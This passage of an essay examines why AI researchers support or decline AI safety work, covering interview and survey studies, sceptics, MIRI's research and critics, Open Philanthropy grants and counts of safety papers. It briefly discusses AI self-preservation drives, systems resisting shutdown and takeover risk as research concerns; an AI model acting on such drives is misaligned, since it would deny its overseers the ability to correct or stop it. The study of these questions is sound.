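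Most participants (76%) had heard of AI safety, but only 41% had heard of AI alignment, which allows a rough test of whether ignorance explains low concern. Of the 55 people who accepted the alignment argument, 30 had not heard of alignment before. People new to the term were nearly as likely to accept the argument (about 53%) as those who already knew it (about 62%), and with so few participants the difference could easily be chance.

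This result suggests that many unconcerned researchers would accept the argument if someone explained it, which supports the ignorance theory. It also suggests that more familiarity would not persuade the rest, because more than a third of those who had already heard of alignment never accepted the argument. Politeness may have raised the share who accepted it, since it is easier to tell an interviewer that an argument is valid than to explain why it is not.

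The exact numbers need some caution. Gates did not ask everyone every question. One person, who knew what the study was about, did most of the sorting of answers into categories, and Gates did not check all of it.

### Changed beliefs and changed work

Gates also asked about working on alignment. Of the 55 people who answered, 13 (24%) were potentially interested. The true share is probably lower, because Gates was less likely to ask people who had rejected the arguments. If nobody else in the sample was interested, the share was 13%.

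Nearly all of the 13 attached conditions. They needed to learn more about the problem, or wanted a more specific research question or some incentive to work on it. Those who declined often felt it was not their problem, because their priorities, skills and positions lay elsewhere. Others wanted to see examples of the risk in current systems, or thought they were too far from the forefront of the field to be useful. Few of these reasons are about P(doom). Most concern the last steps between belief and support, which are deciding that work done now can help and that one should do it oneself. A safety organisation could address several of them, for example by publishing well-defined problems and paying people to work on them.

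When Gates contacted the participants again five to six months later, 51% said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had caused them to do something new at work.

The 51% who reported a "lasting effect" could include people who were alarmed, people who only thought about the subject now and then, and people who came away less worried. The project that had interviewed them also collected these answers, and there was no comparison group to show how many would have changed their minds anyway. The 15% who reported a new action might have started a research project or only read a single paper at work. Still, if the reports are accurate, up to about fifteen researchers changed something about their work after one conversation, which is a good result for 97 conversations even if only a few of the changes were large.

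### Field's two outlooks

Field based his questionnaire on Gates's interviews. He took 42 transcripts, had the language model Claude extract the main objections and counterarguments, and rewrote the nine most common as statements to agree or disagree with. His respondents therefore judged objections that researchers had made, although another extraction method might have produced a different nine.

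He found that the answers formed two clusters. In the first, which he calls "AI as a controllable tool", respondents who thought future AIs would have no goals of their own (37% of the sample) also tended to think that people could always switch off a misbehaving system (35%) and that others overstate catastrophic risks. They tended to want AGI sooner. In the second, "AI as an uncontrollable agent", respondents who expected advanced systems to develop drives towards self-preservation and control (51%) tended to think researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

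The clusters describe tendencies among beliefs and don't divide researchers cleanly into two camps. Of the respondents, 77% agreed that researchers should be concerned and 43% that the risks are overstated, so at least a fifth probably agreed with both. The overlap would be about 33% if the two answers were unrelated. It is presumably somewhat smaller, since the statements belong to opposite clusters, but 20% to 33% is still a large group. Field's diagram also makes the division look sharper than it is, because he included only the statements with the strongest correlations.

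People in the overlap may have a moderate view. Someone who thinks the chance of catastrophe is 1% and has just read that a famous scientist puts it at 50% could sincerely say both that researchers should be concerned and that people exaggerate the risk.

#### Knowing the words

Field also measured how well respondents knew certain terms, and concludes that scepticism may stem more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with it. The paper's abstract gives 21% as the share of experts who had heard of "instrumental convergence", the technical name for the idea behind Gates's argument about instrumental incentives, but 21% is the share who knew the term fairly well or well. Another 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it, which leaves about 16% who knew a little. At least 37% had therefore heard of the term, and more if any of the 63% had "only heard" of it.

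| Term | Knew it fairly well or well | Had at most heard of it |
|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | 47% | 33% |
| Scalable oversight | 23% | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | 21% | 63% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | 8% | 77% |

(Scalable oversight means ways for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves. Coherent extrapolated volition is the proposal that an AI should pursue what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed.)

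Some respondents knew an idea without knowing the term for it. Half agreed that self-preservation drives would emerge in advanced AI, which is close to what instrumental convergence predicts, but only 37% knew even a little about that term. At least one respondent in seven therefore accepted the idea without knowing its name. The machine-learning part of the test was also demanding. Of the respondents, 43% had at most heard of empirical risk minimisation, a standard concept in machine-learning theory, but few people would conclude from this that they don't understand machine learning.

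Respondents who were more familiar with instrumental convergence tended to agree less that catastrophic risks are overstated. The correlation was weak (−0.23), with familiarity accounting for about 5% of the variation in answers.

A handful of safety researchers, who know the vocabulary from their work, account for part of even that. There were at most ten of them, and the averages Field gives for them are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests there were seven. By a rough calculation, if they scored two points higher than everyone else on the five-point familiarity scale, they alone would produce a correlation of about −0.15, even if familiarity made no difference among the others.

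Some relationship probably remains without the seven safety researchers. Among respondents who knew scalable oversight well, 15% (about four of 26) thought that people could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest. If all seven safety researchers were among the 26, none of them can have agreed, given their very low average, so the figure for the others would be four out of 19, or 21%. That is about half of 41%, though it is based on only four people.

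It is also unclear whether reading about alignment makes people worry or worried people are more likely to read about it. Field found that the most concerned respondents knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning. A sceptic could use his method to argue, on about equally weak evidence, that concern about AI comes from not understanding how it works.

### What a short reading does

A randomised experiment can separate these explanations, because the researcher decides who reads what. Field randomly assigned each respondent one of four short texts and asked for their views on the nine statements before and after reading it. One was an excerpt by Stuart Russell on why alignment is hard. Another came from Bill Joy's *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, a well-known warning mostly about technologies other than AI. The third was a vivid near-future scenario from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational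 Awareness*. The fourth, used as a baseline, was a WIRED article on blocking malicious uses of AI, which mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk.

Agreement that the risks are overstated fell slightly and agreement that researchers should be concerned rose slightly, but both changes could have been due to chance. Readers of the alarming scenario responded much like readers of the WIRED article. Respondents found Russell's text the most plausible. One complained that a reading contained "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events", and another that the writer had naively extended a trend from a few data points.

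Field takes the small shifts as a sign that the two worldviews are robust. That may be right, but the experiment could not have detected a subtle effect. Only 87 of the 111 respondents got past the reading, or about 22 per text, and the 24 who dropped out may have differed from those who stayed. The reading took less than five minutes. Respondents had also answered the same statements shortly before, and many people like to keep their answers consistent. The result is good evidence that a page or two from the right author is not enough to alarm researchers, but it provides little evidence about what a book, a course or a long conversation would do.

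Field's result contrasts sharply with Gates's follow-up, in which half of the participants reported a lasting effect. People can raise objections and get answers in a conversation, but not when reading a text. The two studies also measured different things. Gates asked participants whether the interview had affected them, while Field compared his readers' answers before and after reading. If Field had asked his readers whether the text had affected their thinking, more of them would probably have said yes than his comparison showed.

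Gates and Collin Burns compared introductory texts in a pilot study with 28 machine-learning researchers. The researchers preferred texts that were more technical, less philosophical and written for a machine-learning audience, usually by other machine-learning researchers. This fits the reception of Russell's excerpt, although his argument is fairly philosophical for a computer scientist. But researchers can like a text without being persuaded by it, and in Field's experiment even the favourite text produced no clear change of opinion.

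The preference for technical writing may reflect a disagreement about what counts as evidence. Field cites a distinction by Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, between two ways of thinking about AI safety. The engineering approach starts with problems that already exist, including small ones that can be expected to grow. The philosophy approach considers very advanced systems and can involve thought experiments that make no sense for current ones. Someone who takes the engineering approach can understand a philosophical argument and still give it little weight, in which case a clearer explanation would not help.

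### Sceptics who know the arguments

Some researchers have examined the case for concern closely and remain unconvinced. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, explained his disagreements with Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Russell in an August 2019 phone call, described in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Ernie Davis*. The disagreements covered whether greater intelligence brings greater power, how hard it is to design a system that people can turn off, and how hard it would be to give an AI safe ethical principles. These are central steps in the argument, so it is very unlikely that Davis rejected it because he was unfamiliar with it.

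In his replies to Kruel, Littman complained that after every robot demonstration somebody asked whether it was the first step towards Skynet, the murderous AI of the *Terminator* films. He thought the public was hypersensitive to the danger and lacked the technical knowledge to assess it. *Conversation with Michael Littman* (2017) records a longer discussion, in which he gave more careful reasons. He still expected human-level machines eventually, but thought they were many breakthroughs away. Deep learning had turned out to be more brittle than he expected, and the published results he tried to replicate often depended on having several settings in just the right range. He concluded that nobody could do productive work on the risks of AGI yet, because it wasn't known what AGI would look like.

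He also complained that the AI risk community was making deductions that were consistent with each other but that nobody had tested against the world. He thought that if nobody can tell whether such work is progress, it probably isn't. He gave MIRI's research as an example when the interviewer asked about it, though he had not meant to single it out. However, he was working on better ways to specify what people want from an AI, which he considered a great research problem and valued for its use in present systems.

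So Littman was doing research that many people would call alignment, while rejecting the reason that safety organisations give for it. To test whether his view depended entirely on his belief that existing techniques could not lead to AGI, the interviewer asked what he would work on if they could. Littman struggled to answer because the idea was so far from what he believed, but he doubted that loss of control would be among the most urgent problems even then. His belief that AGI was many breakthroughs away looks weaker after the progress since 2017, but his objection to untested deductions does not depend on that belief.

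Knowing the arguments well does not seem to guarantee agreement. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports interviews with 17 AI safety experts about how human-level AI might turn out and what the field should do. Many held the traditional view that the main threat is a takeover by misaligned AI, but the interviewer met more opposition to such views than expected, and the experts were split on many important questions. Almost all of them had presumably read far more than any of Field's respondents.

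The most thorough attempt to argue people into agreement was an adversarial collaboration that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2023, after its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. In an adversarial collaboration, people with opposing views work together to find out why they disagree. This one recruited 22 forecasters and specialists, half of them concerned about AI and half sceptical, who spent weeks reading, discussing and looking for questions whose answers would change their minds. The concerned group's median estimate of the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. Neither group moved much towards the other.

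They also searched for events before 2030 that would bring their views closer together. One of the best they found was expected to narrow the twenty-point gap by only about one percentage point. But when the institute asked about severe harm from AI over the next thousand years, including large falls in population and very low well-being as well as extinction, the two groups' medians were 40% and 30%. Much of the disagreement therefore seems to be about how soon and how suddenly things could go wrong. The study is only indirect evidence about the field, because most of the sceptics were skilled forecasters rather than AI researchers, but ignorance was clearly not the cause of the disagreement.

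Ignorance of the arguments probably explains a modest part of researchers' low concern. In 2022 more than half of Gates's participants had not heard of AI alignment, and many of them accepted the argument once somebody explained it, so there must be other researchers a conversation would persuade. But ignorance does not explain the sceptics who know the case well, the newcomers who rejected it, or the larger number who accepted it and carried on with their work. Bengio was in the last group for years after reading a draft of Russell's book.

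Better explanations would do little to persuade researchers who want a different kind of evidence. Littman wanted tested claims, and some of Gates's participants wanted examples of the danger in current systems before they would consider working on it. In early 2022 an interviewer had few striking examples to offer. After the incidents of summer 2026, an interviewer could start with things AI agents have done, so the answers Gates collected may not reflect how researchers would respond now.

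## One organisation and its critics: the Machine Intelligence Research Institute

MIRI is the best-documented example of an organisation that people declined to support even though they took its subject seriously. Its critics include a co-founder of DeepMind, a former MIRI director of research and a funder that later gave MIRI millions of dollars. Several published their reasons, and MIRI often replied.

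### What MIRI set out to do

For its first decade or so, the institute mainly wrote for the public, tried to win over influential intellectuals and co-hosted a conference called the Singularity Summit. It also did a lot to define the alignment problem. According to Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025, the institute was writing about the problem in depth by 2001, when very few other people were. In 2013 it moved to full-time technical research, on a programme it called Agent Foundations.

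MIRI wanted to know what reliable reasoning would look like in a very capable machine before anybody built one. Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, describes the method in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (2016). Researchers imagined designing an aligned AI with unrealistically large resources, such as a computer the size of Jupiter, and looked for obstacles they still could not overcome. A problem that nobody can solve with such a computer probably has no reliable solution on a real one either.

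One such obstacle was logical uncertainty. Ordinary probability theory handles uncertainty about facts, such as whether it is raining in Paris, but not uncertainty about calculations. The definition of π determines its 10^100th digit, so under the usual axioms the statement "that digit is 7" has probability 0 or 1. But nobody can do the calculation, and a sensible reasoner would put the probability at about 1 in 10. MIRI looked for rules that would produce such estimates, because even a superintelligent machine would have to judge many statements it had no time to prove, including statements about what its own code would do.

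Self-reference was another problem. Suppose an AI will replace itself with a new version only after proving that the new version is safe. The new version also makes its decisions by proving things, so the AI has to trust proofs from a system much like its own. But no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. The AI can instead trust a slightly weaker successor, which trusts a weaker one still, but this allows only a fixed number of upgrades.

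MIRI did not expect anyone to build AGI out of theorem provers. Soares agreed that real systems would rely on heuristics, or rules of thumb, but argued that a heuristic that approximates an unworkable ideal will probably not work well either. He also argued that logic happened to be the best tool available for writing down claims about programs.

### The early critics

In 2009, shortly before he co-founded DeepMind, Shane Legg criticised the institute's strategy on his blog. As he understood it, the institute considered AGI so dangerous that only a single, centrally coordinated project with a provably correct design could produce something safe. He called this "betting on one horse, and a highly constrained horse at that", and expected it to fail. He would have preferred a kind of venture-capital firm for AGI that backed several promising teams, dropped those that made no progress and developed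 general ideas about safety at the same time. Once a team was making good progress, everyone would concentrate on making its design as safe as possible.

If the institute was right that the first careless AGI could kill everyone, Legg's plan would have funded several teams that could each cause a disaster, instead of one. The plan also depended on a reasonably long gap between serious progress and serious danger. Legg was right about the designs, since companies built today's systems by training neural networks and can prove little about them. But the leading teams now compete with each other, and no parent organisation can tell one of them to stop.

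Ben Goertzel, an AGI developer who had been the institute's director of research, objected in 2010 to what he called its "Scary Idea" that anyone who builds advanced AGI without first proving it safe will very probably end the human race. He accepted that AGI carried risks but could not find a clear written argument for near-certain disaster, so he pieced one together. In his reconstruction, human values are complicated and fragile, so a mind picked at random from all possible minds would almost certainly not share them, and it would soon be too powerful to correct. Goertzel answered that people would design and teach the early AGIs, not pick them at random, and could learn a lot by watching them.

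Goertzel's complaint about the missing argument was fair. Luke Muehlhauser, who became the institute's director in 2011, published a long written debate with him the next year, but no book-length version of the argument appeared until Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in 2014. Open Philanthropy later called that book the most detailed argument for a particular risk from AI, without endorsing all of it.

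In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, criticised both the argument and the organisation. He thought that an AGI which maximised a supposedly friendly goal would be extremely dangerous, because any mistake in the theory or the code could be fatal. He also thought the institute had neglected "tool AI", advanced AI that would give answers without acting on them, just as Google Maps works out and displays the best route but doesn't drive the car. Such an AI might be much safer than an agent, and might well be developed first.

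Yudkowsky replied that people can easily check a route but may be unable to check a plan devised by a far more capable system. A tool that ranks plans also needs a correct idea of "best", so building one still requires solving the alignment problem. Both men had a point. Question-answering chatbots arrived before capable agents, as Karnofsky had thought plausible, but companies then turned the same models into agents because agents are more useful.

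The institute said less in reply to Karnofsky's criticism of it as an organisation. He noted that it lacked impressive endorsements, resisted testing whether its work was any good, and believed, apparently without good grounds, that its people were unusually rational. Muehlhauser accepted much of what Karnofsky said about its past competence and said the institute was working to improve. Karnofsky advised even people who had already decided to give to this cause not to donate to the institute for the time being.

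Kruel, whose interview series began around this time, asked the mathematician John Baez whether he would choose the Singularity Institute if somebody let him pick the charity for a $100,000 donation. Baez had interviewed Yudkowsky for his blog, had read most of the institute's case and had been interested in AI since about 1980, but he was devoting his own time to climate change and other environmental problems. He thought it was a wider problem that different communities of intelligent people disagreed about which threats mattered most and hardly talked to each other.

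Kruel's own answer to the question was no. He thought there were good reasons for such an organisation to exist, but saw no reason to believe it needed more money, since it already received about $500,000 a year and published no progress report. Another reader pointed out that anyone could look up its finances in its tax filings, which showed $432,139 in gifts for 2009. That answers the complaint about secrecy, but donors who look up the salaries still can't tell what the research achieved. Kruel added that the risk itself might deserve more funding, "but differently".

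### Open Philanthropy's review in 2016

By 2016 Karnofsky was executive director of Open Philanthropy, which had made AI risk a priority and was considering a grant to MIRI. Open Philanthropy's staff found MIRI's research so hard to judge that they set up their own version of peer review. MIRI submitted five results from the previous eighteen months that it thought particularly noteworthy, although Open Philanthropy had asked it to favour the work of newer staff.

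Four technical advisers read the first four papers: Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic. Each paper had two readers from this group. Open Philanthropy also recruited outside reviewers, seven of them computer science professors and one a graduate student. Daniel Dewey, who ran its work on AI risk, spent about 100 hours trying to understand how the research would make AI safer. Before the reviews came in, Open Philanthropy asked Soares to predict them.

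| Work submitted | Subject | Outside reviewers | Soares's forecast that they would call it "good" | Reception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection in HOL, a proof-checking system | Programs that check proofs about similar programs | 1 | 10% | Technically impressive |
| Optimal predictors (draft) | Estimating answers that are too costly to compute | 2 | 25% | Very mixed |
| Inductive coherence | Probabilities for unproved mathematical statements | 2 | 20% | Apparently correct, but of doubtful importance |
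| Online learning with unbounded delays | Learning when the answers arrive late | 2 | 8% | Easy and impractical, with gaps in the proofs |
| Logical induction (not yet written up) | A combination of the previous two | 0 | None given | Seen only by Dewey and Christiano |

Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) contains the opinions on the reflection, coherence and delays papers. The outside reviewer of the reflection paper guessed that only about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately. The reviewer called the result an important milestone and wanted to see follow-up work, but noted that the researchers had not yet tried their method on an actual self-updating program.

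Both advisers who read the same paper doubted that it mattered much for safety. They expected advanced AI to reason mostly by heuristics, as people do, and not to run into Gödel's theorem. One still thought the work about as promising as other safety research, most of which was speculative. The other thought it less promising than usual, and said that if AI did depend on theorem proving, it was probably further away, leaving time to deal with the problem later.

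The coherence paper did worse. It describes a program that assigns a probability to any statement in arithmetic and improves its answer the longer it runs. One professor could not see why the properties the paper requires of these probabilities were the right ones, and complained that the researchers did not seem to be thinking about such questions. The program is also extremely slow. Its running time is double-exponential, meaning that if *n* measures how far the program has got, the number of steps grows roughly like 2 to the power of 2^*n*. That is about four billion steps at *n* = 5 and a number with more than 300 digits at *n* = 10. The professor also suspected that nobody could tell how close an early answer was to the final one, which would make the early answers useless for decisions. The professor described MIRI's researchers as smart people with "no real computer science sensibilities",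 but based this on a quick look at their other papers.

Soares replied that MIRI was not looking for a practical algorithm. The best existing theory of ideal prediction, Solomonoff induction, describes a calculation that no computer could finish, so a method that finishes eventually is progress, however slow it is. This is a reasonable answer for a mathematician, but it does not help a donor who wants to know whether the work will affect any real machine.

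Reviewers were harshest about the delays paper. It considers a learner who follows the advice of several forecasters but has to wait longer and longer to find out who was right. If the waits grow exponentially, the learner has seen only about log *T* of the results by time *T*, and cannot work out which forecaster to trust. The paper proves that, under some strong added assumptions, the learner's predictions eventually become as good as the best possible ones. One reviewer thought a competent graduate student could derive the main results in a day or two. Another thought an expert could do it in a couple of weeks, and found mistakes in the proof of a central lemma that looked fixable with considerable effort.

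Open Philanthropy concluded that the work was "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive", except for the reflection paper. Its staff compared the total output to what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. MIRI had spent $1.65 million in 2015. The advisers also agreed that the research was especially unlikely to help if transformative AI arrived through deep learning within twenty years (by 2036). Ten years later, all the leading systems are based on deep learning, so this judgement looks better than it did then.

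#### Whether the reviewers could tell

Soares had warned that reviewers were unlikely to be impressed, and Open Philanthropy reports that MIRI expected this whether or not it had made real progress. If MIRI was right, the poor reviews are very weak evidence against its research. Suppose good research of this kind has a 20% chance of impressing outsiders and worthless research has a 10% chance. Someone who initially thinks the research is equally likely to be good or worthless, and then learns that outsiders were not impressed, should lower the chance that it is good only from 50% to 47%.

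MIRI had some grounds for this defence. It was interested in the coherence and delays papers mainly as a pair, because the simplest methods for respecting logic and for learning from patterns turned out to be incompatible. Soares had meant to submit the two papers as a single result. Yudkowsky had also argued before the review that the most useful ideas in AI safety would look obvious afterwards, so difficulty was the wrong thing to measure. But Soares's forecasts were not especially accurate. He gave the reflection paper only a 10% chance of a good outside review, and it did best. He also said he would be quite surprised if reviewers found serious technical flaws, but they found some in the delays paper, and MIRI published a list of corrections to it that year.

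If this defence is right and expert reviewers can't tell good work from bad, donors are even less able to, and they can reasonably prefer an organisation whose results they can check. Karnofsky made roughly this complaint in 2012.

Soares traced the disagreement to two questions. MIRI thought it would be very hard to align a smarter-than-human AI without a principled understanding of how it reasons, and the advisers were less sure. MIRI was also more hopeful than the advisers that basic research could influence which kind of AI came first. Neither question has much to do with how large the risk is if nobody acts, so a survey about P(doom) would not have revealed the disagreement.

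### Why Open Philanthropy paid anyway

Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000, having decided against a grant of $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have paid for four to six more researchers. It had concluded that it could make a case for any amount from nothing to the full grant. MIRI (2016) called the $500,000 the largest grant it had received to date.

The reasons for giving had little to do with the five results. The staff were unsure of their verdict, partly because Christiano, who had thought about these topics longest, was also the most optimistic about MIRI. They expected MIRI to attract new people to the field and to notice ways standard approaches could fail. They also wanted to reward its early work on the alignment problem and to pay for the time MIRI's senior staff had spent on the review.

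However, they thought MIRI might be driving people away. They believed its undiplomatic communication had often made mainstream researchers dismiss the alignment problem, or avoid safety work for fear of being associated with MIRI. That would be a serious harm, because an organisation that discourages more researchers than it recruits can do net harm even if its theorems are useful. Open Philanthropy gave no figures. The only rough test is AI Impacts' 2022 survey, where including MIRI's logo in the invitation made no difference to the response rate, but answering a questionnaire associates a researcher with MIRI much less publicly than taking a job does.

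A year later the funding more than doubled. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017) announced a grant of $3.75 million over three years, made mainly because one outstanding machine-learning researcher had written a very positive review of logical induction, the result that outsiders had not seen in 2016. Logical induction treats probabilities as prices in a betting market on mathematical statements, and sets them so that no trader with a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits at limited risk. The advisers were still sceptical on balance. But Open Philanthropy now had more reason to think that MIRI's research had a real chance of being extremely valuable, and because it had made more grants in the field, it worried less that a large one would look like an endorsement.

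Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2019) records a further $2.65 million over two years. Open Philanthropy made its largest grant to MIRI in 2020, giving $7.7 million, of which about $1.5 million came from Ben Delo, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur. MIRI (2020) calculated that Open Philanthropy's support would total $4.38 million a year, or roughly 60% of MIRI's budget. That annual amount is nearly nine times the 2016 figure. Yet for both the 2019 and 2020 grants, Open Philanthropy wrote that its view of the basic pros and cons was much the same as before, and that a committee had set the amount by combining its members' judgements.

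Open Philanthropy's payments to MIRI were therefore a poor guide to its opinion of MIRI's research. That opinion improved somewhat in 2017 and then stayed about the same, while the payments kept growing. It is just as easy to assume wrongly that researchers who give nothing think poorly of an organisation, when some of them may think quite well of it.

### Criticism from safety experts

MIRI's critics also include many people inside AI safety. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, Euan McLean of the research organisation FAR AI interviewed 17 people between March 2023 and February 2024 and asked them what mistakes the field had made. Nine thought it had relied too much on Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's theoretical arguments. Two criticised MIRI's research for depending on idealised models of agents, such as AIXI.

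Evan Hubinger defended MIRI by saying that when it did most of its theoretical work, nobody had highly capable general-purpose models to experiment on, so theory was the best anyone could do. He now thinks the best work is all empirical. His defence is only partly convincing, because one of the 2016 reviewers had named an empirical alternative. The reviewer pointed to a popular learning algorithm that systematically overestimated how well things would go. Researchers had found the bias, corrected it and improved the performance of real systems, and the reviewer thought good research on reasoning failures would look like that.

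Ajeya Cotra, who worked at Open Philanthropy, thought that researchers at places like MIRI had been too secretive. MIRI feared that its insights would help companies build more powerful AI, a fear that had also come up when Yudkowsky asked Demski whether he would publish. Cotra considered secrecy a sign of poor results, because secret work gets little feedback and people with an impressive result are tempted to share it. MIRI's record fits her suspicion, since it announced in 2018 that it would keep most of its new research private by default and said in 2020 that this research had largely failed.

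Four of the 17 thought that some people in the field push views that are too extreme or strange, such as Yudkowsky's confidence in disaster. David Krueger disagreed and thought people were too timid about saying that AI might take over.

Nobody from MIRI took part. McLean approached several of its staff, but none was available. He regards this as a serious gap because so many interviewees criticised the organisation. Hubinger, who had worked there before moving to Anthropic, was the closest to a representative. The criticisms are still informative, since everyone McLean interviewed took existential risk at least somewhat seriously.

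### From theorems to a bestseller

MIRI gave up on its original plan. In 2023 Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* magazine that governments should shut down all large AI training runs. In January 2024 MIRI announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of research, because it thought alignment research very unlikely to succeed in time. Its main aim was now an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. The Agent Foundations researchers left later that year.

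Since the change, machine-learning researchers can support MIRI without having to judge unfamiliar mathematics, but only if they want governments to stop the most ambitious work in their field. Few respondents to the 2024 ESPAI favoured even a much slower pace of AI progress.

Yudkowsky and Soares made their case to the public in September 2025 with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a bestseller whose title fairly summarises their argument. Nobody seems to have surveyed AI researchers about the book, so the evidence of how they received it is a few published reactions, mostly from people already interested in safety.

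Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist and AI researcher who heads FLI, called it the most important book of the decade. Bengio recommended it more mildly, as a way to bring out risks that society needs to consider. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the safety organisation Redwood Research, was happy to recommend it and thought most of it was the best explanation of misalignment for a general audience. But its thesis did not persuade him, and he thought the book ignored crucial counterarguments and made poor recommendations. Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who also works at OpenAI, praised the writers' honesty about what they believe and want. He rejected their sharp division between a time before AI is dangerous, when people can learn from mistakes, and a time after, when they get only one attempt.

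Barak's objection resembles what Goertzel said fifteen years earlier about learning from early systems. It also concerns how much warning people will get, a question that divided the forecasters in the 2023 adversarial collaboration and several of Gates's interviewees. MIRI has changed its name, leaders and most of its activities since 2010, but its critics still dispute the same step of the argument.

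### Organisations that researchers did work with

Other bodies with similar worries have had much less trouble winning researchers' cooperation. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is the most striking example because, like MIRI, it is an independent non-profit. According to the *FLI 2016 Annual Report* (2017), FLI awarded $7.1 million to 37 research teams, an average of about $190,000 each, and the teams had already published scores of papers. Open Philanthropy contributed $1,186,000 to the programme, more than twice its first grant to MIRI.

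The programme funded many teams trying different approaches, as Legg had wanted in 2009, although FLI was paying them to make AI safe rather than to build AGI. Researchers could join without having to leave their universities, adopt MIRI's methods or agree with FLI about extinction. The comparison is not quite fair to MIRI, because FLI was giving money away while MIRI was asking for it, and hundreds of researchers will apply to almost any funder that offers large grants in their field.

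Stuart Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), founded at Berkeley in 2016, resembles MIRI more closely. Russell shared MIRI's central worry about badly specified goals, and the two groups worked on some of the same problems, including how to build an AI that does not resist being switched off. MIRI examined "utility indifference", in which the AI is designed to value being switched off and staying on equally, but the first proposal for doing this did not work. CHAI's researchers modelled a robot that is unsure what its user wants. They showed that such a robot has a reason to let the user switch it off, because the user's decision is evidence of what the user wants.

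CHAI's paper was also theoretical and tested no advanced system, so empirical methods can't explain why AI researchers found it easier to accept. But it used concepts familiar to them, it appeared at a leading AI conference, and one of its writers had co-written the field's standard textbook. In 2016 Open Philanthropy gave CHAI $5.6 million over five years, about twice as much per year as MIRI got. Bostrom had described the advantage of being part of a university in 2011, when a student in Oxford asked him whether to donate to his institute or Yudkowsky's. He avoided choosing, but said that a university institute can much more easily attract postdoctoral researchers and get policymakers' attention, while an independent one can more easily hire people without the usual credentials.

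METR's success depended more on timing. It began as a team inside a non-profit that Christiano founded, and by early 2023 it was testing GPT-4 before release with OpenAI's cooperation. Companies could use its tests, and the results did not depend on a long argument about superintelligence. Nobody could have founded such an organisation in 2005, because there were no models worth testing.

These comparisons cannot separate the effects of academic standing, shared methods and timing, because CHAI and METR differ from MIRI in several ways at once. MIRI's own reflection paper is slightly better evidence, because comparing it with MIRI's other papers holds the organisation constant. It appeared at a peer-reviewed conference, and one of its two writers, Ramana Kumar, was a major contributor to the software it extended. It was the only submitted paper that clearly impressed its outside reviewer,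 and FLI paid for the follow-up work. So researchers could respect work from MIRI when it addressed an existing research community in that community's terms. Both advisers who read the paper still doubted it would do much for safety.

MIRI is too unusual for its difficulties to be typical of safety organisations. Few others have combined such unfamiliar mathematics with secrecy, a controversial founder and near-certainty of disaster. Its known critics are not typical AI researchers either. Legg and Goertzel were trying to build AGI, Karnofsky was giving away money, and Open Philanthropy's advisers had already chosen to spend time on AI risk. They had all looked closely at MIRI, whereas most AI researchers have probably never considered supporting it.

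## Where researchers put their work and money

AI researchers publish far more safety work than they did a few years ago, but most of it comes from people with no visible tie to a safety organisation. This fits the surveys, in which most researchers wanted more safety research and few named extinction as their main worry. The figures on papers, staff and grants all have serious gaps, and many of the people who collect them want the field to grow.

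### Papers on safety

Any count of safety research depends on what qualifies, and *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) says there is no consensus on which topics belong to the field. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) at Georgetown University uses a very broad definition in *Still a drop in the bucket*. It trained a machine-learning model to recognise safety articles and estimates that researchers released about 45,000 between 2018 and 2023, roughly 2% of all AI research. The yearly number quadrupled, but safety remained a tiny part of the total because so many other AI papers came out. An earlier edition, *The state of global AI safety research*, lists algorithmic fairness and gender bias among the themes, so a paper on whether a hiring program discriminates against women would probably count. ETO warns that its model sometimes picks out the wrong articles, and the count leaves out work published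 only in Chinese.

A 2026 count, *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, uses a narrower definition but finds a higher share. It covers all 55,794 papers that three leading conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) accepted from 2019 onwards, except for NeurIPS 2026, which has not yet taken place. A language model used titles and abstracts to sort the papers into four classes, with fairness and general reliability kept separate from safety. Safety's share rose from 0.3% in 2019 (nine papers) to 8.3% in 2026 (999 papers). BlueDot, which runs courses for people who want to work in AI safety, gave the project a grant.

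| Subject | Meaning | Papers, 2019–2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Working out what happens inside a model | 657 |
| Alignment training | Training models to behave as intended | 457 |
| Adversarial robustness | Resisting inputs designed to fool a model | 298 |
| Red-teaming | Attacking a model to find its faults | 286 |
| Scheming and deception | Models that hide what they are doing | 34 |
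| Agent foundations | Theory of ideal reasoners, MIRI's old programme | 27 |
| Control | Limiting the harm a misaligned model could do | 9 |

Companies need some of this research to make products people will buy, whether or not AI could kill anyone. The subjects that are worth studying only if AI systems might turn against people are near the bottom of the table. The project did not score papers for their relevance to existential risk, because language models judge it badly and human judges sometimes disagree.

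The project also searched the papers' affiliations and acknowledgements for safety organisations, training programmes and funders. It found a link in five of the nine safety papers from 2019, and in 150 (16%) of the 954 it could retrieve from 2026. The number of safety papers without a link grew from four to about 800. The project estimates that its search missed about 10% of affiliations, but correcting for that would add only one or two percentage points to the 16%. The list of organisations also included AI companies and Mila, the Montreal institute that Bengio founded, so the share linked to independent safety organisations is even smaller.

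Counting only conference papers understates the output of safety organisations, which publish much of their work as blog posts, reports and preprints. But this undercount does not explain the 800 papers by people outside those organisations.

### Staff and trainees

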